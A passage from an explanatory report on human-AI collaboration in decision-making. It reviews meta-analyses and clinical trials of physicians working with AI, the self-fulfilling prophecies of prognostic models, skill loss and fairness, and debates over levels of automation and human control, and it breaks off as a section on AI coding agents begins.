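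### What the experiments have found on average

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a follow-up analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the first.

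| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the experiments | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Results included | 370 | 1,955 |
| Pair compared with the person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

(The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.)

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. This comparison is slightly unfair to the pair, because choosing whichever scored higher in an experiment tends to favour the one that got lucky. But luck is unlikely to explain the size of the gap, and results also differed greatly between tasks.

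In the 2024 analysis, pairs of a person and an AI lost accuracy when choosing between set options (−0.27) and seemed to gain when creating something, such as a text or an image (+0.19). The estimated gain came from only 34 results and could have been zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work contains routine parts that an AI can fill in, while in most decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then picked between the two answers. Only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance.

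Whether the person or the AI performed better alone mattered even more. When the person was better, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Another possible reason, based on the formula above, is that as models improve, people have fewer mistakes to correct and more correct answers they could wrongly change. If a model is right 97% of the time, a physician who corrects half its mistakes gains 1.5 cases in 100, but she loses more than that if she also wrongly changes 2% of its correct answers.

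For the 2026 analysis, AI agents searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and they repeat this as new studies appear. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of a sample of decisions at the first screening and 83% after a full reading. The estimate for complementarity is less certain than the one for augmentation, because only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI alone. Excluding outlying experiments reduces the shortfall from 0.35 to 0.20, which is still statistically significant.

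Pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This fits the suggestion from 2024, but Vaccaro and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and other features of those experiments could explain the result. Explanations had made no significant difference in 2024, but here they were associated with larger gains over the person alone. They may not have improved anyone's judgement, since in several trust experiments explanations mainly made people agree with the AI more often.

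Reviews of medical studies report similar results. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes Liu and colleagues' meta-analysis of 52 studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians but that complementarity was less common than expected. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found only ten eligible studies of clinicians working with language models. Two of them measured diagnostic accuracy, and their combined estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a very large drop in accuracy or a very large gain.

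### When the AI does better without the person

Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult written kidney cases to 97 participants, most of them board-certified physicians. One group worked alone. The other listed up to three diagnoses, saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could then revise the list. The right diagnosis was on the list in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

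The physicians gave up a correct answer because of the AI in only one of 69 cases. They lost accuracy by not accepting good suggestions. In 178 cases they started with a wrong answer and GPT-5 had the right one, but they ended with the right answer in only 85. By contrast, many people in the experiments with planted errors followed bad advice.

The trial also shows why a study needs a separate group without AI. Within the AI group, accuracy rose 32 points, from 25.4% before the suggestions to 57.5% afterwards, but the gap between the two groups was only 20 points. The AI group may have put less effort into a first answer that they knew they could revise, or may have been slightly weaker by chance.

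In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the AI and the clinician each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. This brought the pair's score much closer to the AI's own, and the remaining gap was not statistically significant. The table compares both trials with two tasks from one earlier experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe. Those tasks used the same design and equally accurate AI but had opposite results.

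| Task | People alone | Together | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Kidney cases (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Diagnostic cases (*From Tool to Teammate*) | 75%, with the usual resources | 82% to 85% | 90% |

These results undermine a common argument for leaving decisions to people, that a person with an AI will be more accurate than either alone. When the AI is clearly stronger and the question is well defined with a known answer, the evidence suggests that the person with the AI is less accurate than the AI alone. In the kidney trial, when physicians gave the final answer, they made about 20 fewer correct diagnoses per 100 cases than the AI did alone.

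The results are weaker evidence about real clinics because somebody had already examined the patients in these written cases and picked out the relevant findings, which is a large part of a physician's work. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review in which language models beat people in only a third of head-to-head comparisons, and less often as the tasks became more realistic, although many of those models are now out of date.

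People also want a physician to decide for reasons other than accuracy, such as the need to weigh a patient's priorities and to have somebody answer for the decision. Anyone who relies on these reasons should still find out how much less accurate decisions are when the physician makes them, and consider whether the AI could settle the factual part and leave the rest to the physician.

### An accurate model can harm patients

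A study can make all three comparisons and still miss what happens to patients, because it scores decisions against an answer key. Treatment decisions often have no answer key, since the right choice is the one that leads to the best outcome. Natarajan and colleagues describe introducing an AI-in-the-loop system as an intervention in an existing process. That process already produced results, so the important measure is how the system changes them.

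*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from advanced lung cancer. A model predicts survival from how fast a tumour is growing. It correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner, so a physician spares them radiotherapy that seems pointless. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients had the most to gain from it.

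Suppose there are 100 patients with each kind of tumour, and that radiotherapy makes no difference to six-month survival for the slow-growing kind.

| | Slow-growing, alive after six months | Fast-growing, alive after six months | Total | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone has radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 100 | 0.60 |
| With the model: only slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 80 | 0.71 |

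AUROC here is the chance that the model ranks a survivor above a patient who died, with ties counted as half. It rose because the physician's decisions made the model's predictions of poor survival come true. A hospital that monitored only the model's performance would see an improvement while 20 more patients died.

Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model can harm patients and still predict accurately, without any unusual assumptions about the treatment. Conversely, if a model identifies people at high risk of a heart attack and their doctors then prevent the attacks, its predictions will look worse because it worked. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simple setting with two groups of patients, that a model whose probabilities are correct both before and after its introduction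 has been useless for the decision. For example, if 40% of a group survived before the model was introduced and 40% still do, changing their treatment has not improved their survival.

Past records reflect past treatment decisions, so more data or a better algorithm will not solve this problem. The most direct test is a cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the system and compare their patients' outcomes. They randomise clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who has learned something from the system cannot forget it when treating the next patient without it.

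### A trial that followed the patients

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. As an officer typed notes, AI Consult, a tool that used OpenAI's GPT-4o, checked them and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. The officer could ignore the advice, so this was an AI-in-the-loop system.

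The researchers gave the tool to 52 of 103 officers, chosen at random. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025, and phoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. Physicians who did not know which officers had the tool then judged whether treatment had failed. Failures included return visits with the same symptoms, the need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups were unevenly spread. For example, one clinic supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the other group. The trial found no clear benefit to patients but could not rule out a modest one.

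Other measures looked much better. When experts reviewed 2,000 visits, officers with AI had 71% higher odds of a better rating for their treatment plans, and they also wrote better notes. An earlier study of about 40,000 visits to the same clinics had linked an almost identical tool to fewer diagnostic and treatment errors. If the researchers had used only these measures, they could easily have concluded that patients were better off. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that studies usually measured short-term performance on a task instead of outcomes for patients or the health system.

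Good advice may fail to reach the patient in part because officers often didn't follow it. Experts rated about 92% of 1,000 red-alert messages as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers fully followed the advice in only 19.5% of these cases and partly followed it in 57.3%. The experts thought 71.6% of the officers' choices about whether to follow it were unjustified. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of the system in the same clinics in 2024, found that its guidance matched local guidelines in 99% of visits, yet clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62%. The system also made actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes.

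Two other trials found clearer benefits. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes one of them, which had 15,965 hospital patients. Software read their electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and warned physicians about those at high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died in the group with warnings and 4.3% in the group without them.

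*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women in the Swedish MASAI trial. The AI sent each scan to one or two radiologists according to its risk and marked suspicious areas, while the comparison group had the usual two readers. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and produced no more false alarms. The main measure was interval cancers, which appear between screenings after a scan that seemed clear. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that screening with AI was not substantially worse.

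None of these three trials had a group in which the AI decided alone, and researchers could hardly have let GPT-4o treat patients in Nairobi by itself. The trials can therefore show whether adding an AI to a clinic helps, but not whether the clinic still needs a person to decide.

### Which part of the system helps?

An ablation study removes one component of a system and tests how the rest performs. For a recommender, a developer can switch off a component and rerun the software on stored data. Natarajan and colleagues call ablation useful for such systems but essential when a person makes the decision. Ablation is also harder in that case because people adapt. A physician who no longer sees an explanation may read the patient's notes more carefully, so researchers have to repeat the test with people.

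*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports a radiology experiment of this kind that varied the form of the AI's advice. Compared with physicians without AI, those who saw the standard output were 5.0 percentage points more accurate and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither gain was statistically significant. Physicians with AI advice did better overall, however, and the format made a large difference, so a study of only one format could have dismissed advice that was useful in another. *From Tool to Teammate* varied the order and found no significant difference between showing the AI's opinion before the clinician's and showing it after.

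The electrocardiogram trial tested a report and a warning message together. Deaths fell mainly among patients the software had classed as high risk, which suggests that the warnings mattered, but testing the report without the message would check this directly. For the steroid warning in the clinic, a good ablation would replace the AI with a fixed reminder to ask every patient about diabetes. If physicians did just as well with the reminder, the hospital would not need the AI for this.

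### Workload, skill and fairness

A system that doesn't improve decisions may still be worth having if it saves work. In MASAI, radiologists had 44% less screen-reading to do, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Because radiologists are in short supply, that would be valuable even if the AI had found no extra cancers. Savings are less common with language models. Consultations in the Kenyan trial lasted a median of 11 minutes with or without AI, and Wang and colleagues found no overall time difference across three studies.

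Researchers also have to count the work that a decision creates for others. AI that highlights polyps during a colonoscopy adds less than a minute to the examination. But according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, it increases the removal of harmless polyps by roughly 11% to 39%, and pathologists then have to examine them. Researchers can't assume that fewer corrections mean less human effort either, because, as Sporring warns, each one may take longer.

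Skill loss takes longer to appear. If the physician who uses model B gradually stops noticing its mistakes, the pair's score will fall from 94 to 86 although the model hasn't changed. She may also do worse on days when the system is down. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes a precise measure, the skilling effect:

$$\lambda_t = E[Q_t \mid \text{AI before } t] - E[Q_t \mid \text{never had AI}]$$

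Here *Q<sub>t</sub>* is the quality of people's decisions at time *t*, when neither group has AI. A negative value means people make worse decisions than they would have if they had never used AI. Comparing people with their own earlier scores is not enough, because they might have improved or declined anyway.

The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it.

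This study compared results before and after, with no group that never had AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections: the patients differed between the two periods, and neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly, though both would be expected to fall if the doctors had lost skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* mentions a later prospective trial that found neither a gain nor a loss.

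Short experiments come closer to the definition. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 585 people to solve mathematics problems with or without an AI assistant. People with the assistant did better while they had it, but solved fewer problems than the others after losing it. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar gap with logic puzzles, at 3.42 correct items a minute for people who had asked for AI help and 3.86 for those who had not. But participants chose whether to ask, so those who did may have been weaker from the start. Both studies tested beginners over a short time, so their results may not apply to a physician with twenty years' experience.

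Measuring fairness requires separate results for each group of people, because an average can hide a large gap. The 94 correct diagnoses might consist of 78 out of 80 for one group of patients and 16 out of 20 for another. Checking only the model's accuracy by group is not enough, since a physician may accept its advice for some patients and reject it for others.

A model that is equally accurate for every group can still perpetuate unfair treatment. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe patients who have done badly because they received poor care. An accurate model will predict that they will do badly again, and a physician may then withhold a scarce treatment that would have helped them. Natarajan and colleagues include fairness among the things no metric can fully capture. Researchers can report how many patients in each group received the treatment and how they fared, but somebody still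 has to judge whether any difference between the groups is justified.

### Models change before the trials finish

An obvious objection to outcome trials is that they are too slow. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and reported on interval cancers in January 2026. The Kenyan trial by Agweyu and colleagues enrolled its patients in only twelve weeks, but its results, published in June 2026, were for a version of GPT-4o from May 2025. Bentegeac and colleagues published results for GPT-5 that same June, and by October Vaccaro and colleagues were using GPT-6 Astra to read papers for their meta-analysis. Agweyu and colleagues accept the objection and call their result a "temporal benchmark".

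Trials also need to be very large when bad outcomes are rare. Agweyu and colleagues planned their trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

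This is a good reason not to judge AI in general by one trial. It is a weaker reason for going back to measuring accuracy, because a better model does not fix everything that goes wrong after it gives its advice. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 was already right in all 93 cases where physicians started with a wrong answer and did not adopt its suggestion. The two meta-analyses also found the same overall pattern with different generations of AI. People might trust a better model more, though, so hospitals shouldn't assume that they will keep ignoring it at the same rate.

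Faster methods exist, but they require more assumptions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest reusing data from an ordinary randomised trial. Researchers take the patients who happened to receive the treatment the model would have recommended, and compare their average outcome with that of patients whose treatment matched current practice. This can take days instead of years, but it assumes that physicians always follow the model, so it evaluates the AI's policy and not the decisions the physician and AI make together. Where a full trial would be too expensive or unethical, van Amsterdam's team recommends models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. These models require data on everything that influenced both the past treatment decisions and the outcomes.

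A hospital that has already tested a system can check each new version on a smaller scale by giving physicians old cases with known answers. Suppose an update makes model B right in 91 of 100 cases instead of 86. To match the 94 correct answers that the physician and model reached together before the update, the physician must now correct at least 3 of the model's 9 mistakes without overturning any of its correct answers. If the new mistakes are so convincing that she catches only one, the pair will be right in at most 92 cases, which is worse than with the less accurate model.

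## Choosing how much to automate and how much control to keep

A hospital can test how well a physician and a model work together only after somebody has decided what each of them does. Engineers have often made that choice with a scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. It has ten levels, which Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, sets out roughly as follows:

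1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It acts, then tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

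At each higher level, the computer does more and the person decides less. From level 7 on, the computer always acts by itself, and the levels differ mainly in what the person finds out afterwards.

In 2000, Sheridan and two colleagues split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a different level of automation at each stage. The software that warns the physician about steroids does much of the gathering and analysis but leaves the choice and the prescription to her, so a single level would describe it badly.

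### Two axes instead of one scale

Shneiderman objects that the scale makes full automation the goal and implies that more automation always means less human control. The Society of Automotive Engineers built the same trade-off into its levels for cars, which run from 0 (the driver does everything) to 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). Shneiderman proposes plotting automation and human control on separate axes, so that a design can be high on both. A thermostat automates the heating, but someone who sets it to 20 degrees controls the temperature better than someone who turns a heater on and off by hand.

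*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, disputes that the old scale was at fault and argues that people misread its levels as a conflict between human and machine. It also cites David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who defend such scales on the grounds that the levels give "semi-autonomous" a definite meaning, let researchers compare the effects of different designs, and can change while a system is running. This is a fair defence of Sheridan, who was surprised at how seriously people took the levels, but a scale that many readers misunderstand can still mislead designers.

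Shneiderman's two axes produce four quadrants:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Playing the piano, cycling, baking | Digital cameras, elevators, surgical robots |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, land mines | Airbags, anti-lock brakes, pacemakers |

An airbag has to inflate before anyone could approve it, so its designers have to make up for the lack of human control by testing it carefully and monitoring it in use. Piano playing involves a lot of human control and little automation because people want to master it themselves. A surgical robot combines high levels of both, since the surgeon directs it and its automation allows more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach.

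Shneiderman recommends combining high human control with high automation for complex, poorly understood tasks whose circumstances vary. He accepts low human control for predictable tasks, such as changing gear in an automatic car.

He also marks two danger zones at the edges of the chart. His example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software could push the plane's nose down. It relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. The designers believed the software could not fail, so the manual did not describe it and Boeing did not train pilots to switch to manual control. Two crashes killed 346 people. The pilots could override the software, but this gave them very little control because nobody had explained the override to them.

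Excessive human control lets people make deadly mistakes that a machine could prevent. On some jets, the pilot can engage reverse thrust only when a gauge in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground. Some cars will not start until the driver passes a breath test. Such limits can be hard to set. In *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused Systems*, Shneiderman (2022) considers a car that cannot go more than 20 miles per hour over the speed limit. It would save many lives but also slow down a parent rushing an injured child to hospital.

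### Tool or teammate?

Shneiderman objects to calling software and the person in charge of it a team, even when the software does a great deal. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances". He thinks designers who picture a teammate will imitate people instead of using what computers do differently, such as advanced sensors and displays that show a lot of information at once. He also worries that users will expect more than the software can deliver. In *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, he adds that people must be able to anticipate what their machines will do, because people are responsible for the results.

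The National Academies committee, writing about military uses, disagreed with his argument. It defined a team as a group whose members each have a role in a common task and depend on how well the others perform theirs. By this definition, a search dog can be a teammate, but a soldier's helmet and map are not. The committee admitted that the AI of 2022 fell well short of a good teammate, but found the idea useful because it directs designers to abilities a tool does not need, such as knowing when to back somebody up. It also said that teammates need not have equal authority, and reported that researchers generally agreed the human should be in charge.

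Both sides therefore put a person in charge, and the word "teammate" does not settle who makes any particular decision. They disagree about how the word affects designers and users. The comparison with dogs shows that a teammate need not be human, but it doesn't resolve the worry about expectations. People don't expect a search dog to explain the plan, but they may assume that software understands a plan because it writes fluent English.

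Experiments could settle part of the debate over whether AI should be more like a tool or a teammate. *What's in a Name?* (2026) examines how calling an AI a teammate, a support or a tool affects people's acceptance of it, and notes that use of "teammate" has outpaced the evidence. The question was still open when a journal published a set of essays on it, *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025). Xu takes a middle position, in which AI is both tool and collaborator as long as people lead and have the final say.

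### Are control and automation really independent?

One of Shneiderman's own examples raises a doubt. He describes four ways to give a hospital patient morphine:

- **Low automation, low control:** a drip delivers a fixed amount.
- **High automation, low control:** a machine varies the dose using the time of day, the patient's activity and readings from sensors, which cannot measure how much pain the patient feels.
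- **Low automation, high control:** the patient squeezes a trigger to get a dose, and a lock prevents another for 6 to 10 minutes and limits the total over a few hours.
- **High automation, high control:** the patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more, and software chooses a suitable dose and explains any limits.

In the third design, the patient decides how much morphine to take, within limits, while in the fourth the software decides. The fourth may well give the patient safer and better pain relief, and so more control over the pain, but it gives them less control over the dose. The two axes are independent only if "control" means getting the result one wants. Giving the machine any single decision, such as the size of a dose, still takes that decision away from the person.

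A camera avoids much of this trade-off by dividing up the decisions. The photographer chooses the composition and the moment, the software sets the focus and aperture, and the photographer can tap the screen to correct the focus if the software focuses on a bush instead of a face. Shneiderman calls this shared control. It works because the photographer can see the picture on the screen and has time to look at it.

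Some decisions have to be made too quickly to ask a person for permission first. For example, the US Air Force has fitted fighter jets with a system that takes over the controls when a plane is about to hit the ground. According to the National Academies, the system has saved several lives, though it may also make pilots complacent.

Shneiderman argues that when a machine acts too fast for people to direct each action, they can still control it over a longer period. With an airliner, automatic systems adjust the engines every millisecond, pilots fly the plane from minute to minute, ground controllers and airline managers change flight plans from hour to hour, and managers use recorded engine data to plan maintenance from week to week. Mars rovers steer around obstacles by themselves, while controllers on Earth choose where to explore.

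This explains well how people control fast machines, but it shifts control from the user to the designer. An engineer who has studied a hundred crashes can adjust the point at which an airbag inflates, but the driver in the next crash still has no say. Shneiderman doesn't specify whose "human control" his vertical axis measures, so a system could score highly because its manufacturer can adjust it, even if the person it affects can do nothing.

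Having too many decisions to review causes a similar problem. Shneiderman would add a control centre where hospital staff monitor hundreds of morphine pumps. Suppose one nurse watches 300 pumps and each raises one alert an hour. She has 12 seconds for each alert, if she does nothing else. She could notice a power failure or a pattern across the ward, but not judge whether each patient is getting the right dose.

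Even when people have time, automation can weaken their ability to use the control they have. The National Academies describe several related findings from decades of research on automated systems:

- People do better with more automation while it works, but tend to do worse when it fails. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect.
- The more reliable the automation is, the less likely its operators are to know what is going on and be ready to take over.
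- Automation frees people to do other work, which then draws their attention away from the automation.

Partial automation kept people better informed than full automation did, but usually not well enough to overcome the problem. Users of a system that starts in the top right of Shneiderman's chart, with high automation and high human control, may therefore lose some of that control as they stop paying attention, even if the software stays the same. In 2013, the crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 had a highly automated aircraft and full authority to fly it by hand. They did not realise that the autothrottle was no longer maintaining their speed, and the plane hit a seawall short of the runway in San Francisco.

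Letting people choose the level of automation may help, because they can prepare for the change. The National Academies cite a 2021 review by Gloria Calhoun, which found that this generally led to better performance and less work than letting the system choose, though few studies were available. But people may be too busy to switch when they most need to.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have also criticised the two axes for leaving out what the user knows, what else they are doing, and how predictable the surroundings are. For example, early antivirus programs often asked users what to do about each suspicious file. This gave users a lot of control, but many could not tell a virus from a harmless file, and they were safer when the software began to quarantine files by itself. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, an Issues in Science and Technology review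 of Shneiderman's later book, similarly points out that a factory may need high automation and low human control.

Shneiderman does recommend different quadrants for different tasks, and he names vigilance and the loss of skill as unsolved problems. But a designer has to assess the task and these risks before using the chart, and the chart doesn't help with that. Shneiderman also acknowledges that researchers lack objective measures of control and autonomy. Without these, nobody can properly test whether the two are independent. The chart is more useful as a statement of what to aim for. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Book Review* (2022) describes it as a call for the most automation that still allows the highest level of human supervision. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) likewise calls the framework "programmatic" rather than an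 account of the mechanism.

### Small tasks inside larger ones

Natarajan and colleagues treat control as belonging either to the AI or to a person. Shneiderman's chart allows for degrees of control, and he would encourage the designers of a video recommender to give viewers more of it even if the software still chose the next video. The two-way division is better for working out who should answer for a decision and how to evaluate the system. It is less helpful for improving a design, because many improvements leave the same side in charge. It also has no obvious place for an airbag, which nobody corrects or approves while it is working.

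The two accounts are closer than they look, because Natarajan and colleagues describe the two arrangements as nested, so one field of work can contain both. Automation works best on well-defined tasks, and people are most needed when a task has not been, or cannot be, fully defined. In medicine, for example, software can check a list of drugs for interactions, but that check is part of caring for a patient who may have several problems with no agreed order of importance. Similarly, in software engineering, Natarajan and colleagues would automate the search for security flaws in a program so that engineers can give more attention to deciding what the program should do.

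In his 2022 article, Shneiderman also divides driving into smaller tasks and gives each a different amount of automation. Parking can be highly automated, while a driver should take full control near emergency vehicles, because a police officer may be directing traffic by hand.

### Three tasks from the table

Natarajan and colleagues illustrate the nesting with a table of twelve tasks, six labelled "automate" and six "collaborate". Three of the tasks they would automate show how much that choice depends on where a task begins and ends.

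| Task | What the AI does | The larger task, labelled "collaborate" |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | Flags suspicious transactions, which people confirm | Investment advice |
| Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease | Analyses patient data such as MRI scans and detects anomalies | Planning treatment |
| Route planning | Computes the best route from traffic and weather data | Driving in a dense city |

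The label "automate" is disputable for fraud detection because people confirm the flags. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day and its software flags 1,000 of them, which the bank stops only if an employee agrees. Nobody looks at the other 999,000, so the label is right for 99.9% of payments but doubtful for the 1,000 flagged ones, which matter most to the customers who made them.

Small changes in procedure would alter this. If a single employee has to get through all 1,000 flags in an eight-hour day, they have less than half a minute for each and will probably confirm most of them. If the software blocks payments immediately and the employee can only release them later, the software has already decided whether a customer's card works at the till. All of these arrangements fit the description "humans confirm". (Investment advice is also not really the larger task around fraud detection,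 only another task in finance, so this pair does not show nesting very well.)

In the Alzheimer's example, the AI does only part of what the task's name covers. Finding an anomaly in a scan is a fairly well-defined problem, but a diagnosis also requires somebody to consider the patient's symptoms and rule out other causes of memory loss, such as depression or a drug's side effects. That is closer to general medical diagnosis, which the same article says is not defined clearly enough to automate. The label suits reading the scan, but a hospital that applied it to the whole diagnosis would be automating much more than the description supports.

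Shneiderman disagrees with Natarajan and colleagues about route planning. He lists choosing a route as something people mostly do, with software showing them the options. Both views can be right, because software can find the fastest route while the driver decides whether to take it or the coast road.

The table does not consider how much harm a mistake would do, and a well-defined task can still be dangerous. *Human-controllable AI* divides tasks by risk instead. Under its scheme, AI may decide routine matters such as data entry, propose decisions under human supervision in areas such as content moderation, and do no more than support people in areas such as robotic surgery. This would give the bank a reason to keep an employee involved even if the software were very good at spotting fraud. But risk cannot be the only test either, because a rule that reserved life-and-death decisions for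 people would make airbags useless.

It also matters whether somebody can undo a mistake. Shneiderman notes that when trading algorithms have caused sudden crashes in financial markets, managers with good records could often repair the damage. The bank can release a payment it blocked by mistake, although the customer may have missed a deadline by then. The bank may never recover a payment it let through to a fraudster.

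### What happens when AI gets better at open-ended tasks

People can make a task easier to automate by changing its surroundings. Engineers could replace human elevator operators partly because an elevator moves in a closed shaft, stops at fixed floors and opens its doors only when it has arrived. Shneiderman gives automatic gearboxes as another example of gradual change. Early ones performed poorly, and engineers took decades to make them shift gears better than most drivers, who can still take over on steep hills or ice.

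The boundary between what to automate and what to leave to people can also move back. Google Flu Trends predicted outbreaks from people's internet searches and worked at first. Then people began to search differently and Google changed its search software, so the predictions failed and Google closed the site. Shneiderman uses the case as a warning about overconfident programmers. The case also shows that a task may be well defined only while the conditions around it stay the same.

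Language models are harder to fit into the nested picture because they can attempt many open-ended tasks that nobody has defined beforehand. Natarajan and colleagues observe that such models suit arrangements in which the AI does most of the work and people monitor it or approve or reject its output. They think the models will remain reactive unless the models come to understand a user's goals, beliefs and uncertainties. That affects whether a model is a good partner, but a model can be good enough to do the work without being one. In the kidney trial, GPT-5 alone gave the right diagnosis more often than the physicians who used it. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through dense cities, a task listed in the table as a job for a human driver.

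Designers can therefore no longer reliably judge what AI can do by how well defined a task is, but they may still be able to use this to judge what people should decide. To do so, they would need to separate tasks that are open-ended because nobody has found a reliable method, which better AI can take over, from those that are open-ended because somebody has to choose what they want. Even if software could predict how the patient with the injured knee would weigh pain against blood sugar, he would have good reason to want to be asked, because he will have to live with the result.

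In practice the two reasons are mixed together, so a company that automates the first kind of task may also automate some of the second without noticing. For example, a treatment plan that an AI produces in one step includes a judgement about how much pain is acceptable. A designer who wants the patient or physician to make that judgement has to present it as a question separate from the plan.

### Questions to answer before building

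Natarajan and colleagues want designers to answer a set of questions before a system goes into use, beginning with whether a task that people already do needs AI at all. The list below is based on their questions and adds points that follow from the problems above.

1. **Is the AI needed?** Shneiderman imagines engineers building a robot to clear an older person's table and load the dishwasher. He would rather put a small dishwasher in or beside the table, so that the person can slide the plates in without help.
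2. **What should get better, and how will anyone know?** The aim may be faster work, better decisions or both. A bank that wants to lose less money to fraud needs a different measure from one that wants to employ fewer investigators, and both should count the honest customers whose payments they block.
3. **Which separate decisions does the task contain?** For each one, the designer should write down who makes it and what happens if that person does nothing. "Fraud detection" is too broad an answer, because letting a payment through, blocking it and closing the account are different decisions.
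4. **How fast, how many and how final are they?** If people cannot keep up with individual cases, they need control over the rules, and the designer should say which people will have it. If nobody can undo a mistake, the system needs more testing before it acts alone.
5. **Could the person really take over?** Any overseer needs understanding, time and the power to intervene. A NATO working group, which the National Academies cite, adds the ability to predict how the system will behave. The designer should check these conditions again after a year of use, when people have had time to lose the habit of paying attention.
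6. **What could go wrong with the data?** Natarajan and colleagues ask how credible the sources are, and whether any bias comes from the data or from the model. For a warning about steroids, this includes finding out how old the blood tests are and which patients have none.
7. **Who can move the boundary later?** Somebody will want to automate more when the model improves or the budget shrinks. The designer should decide in advance who may approve that, what evidence they need, and how the organisation would go back if the change turned out badly, including whether it would still have people who know how to do the work.

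## How authority shifts when AI agents carry out the work

The software in the clinic can warn the physician about steroids, but nothing happens to the patient until she writes a prescription. An AI agent can act as well as advise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A person gives the agent a goal, and the agent makes many small decisions and acts on them. The person sees only some of these decisions, often after the agent has acted.

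### One software task from instruction to release

Suppose a developer at the hospital wants the steroid warning to show the date of the blood test it is based on, so that physicians can spot an old result. He gives the job to a coding agent.

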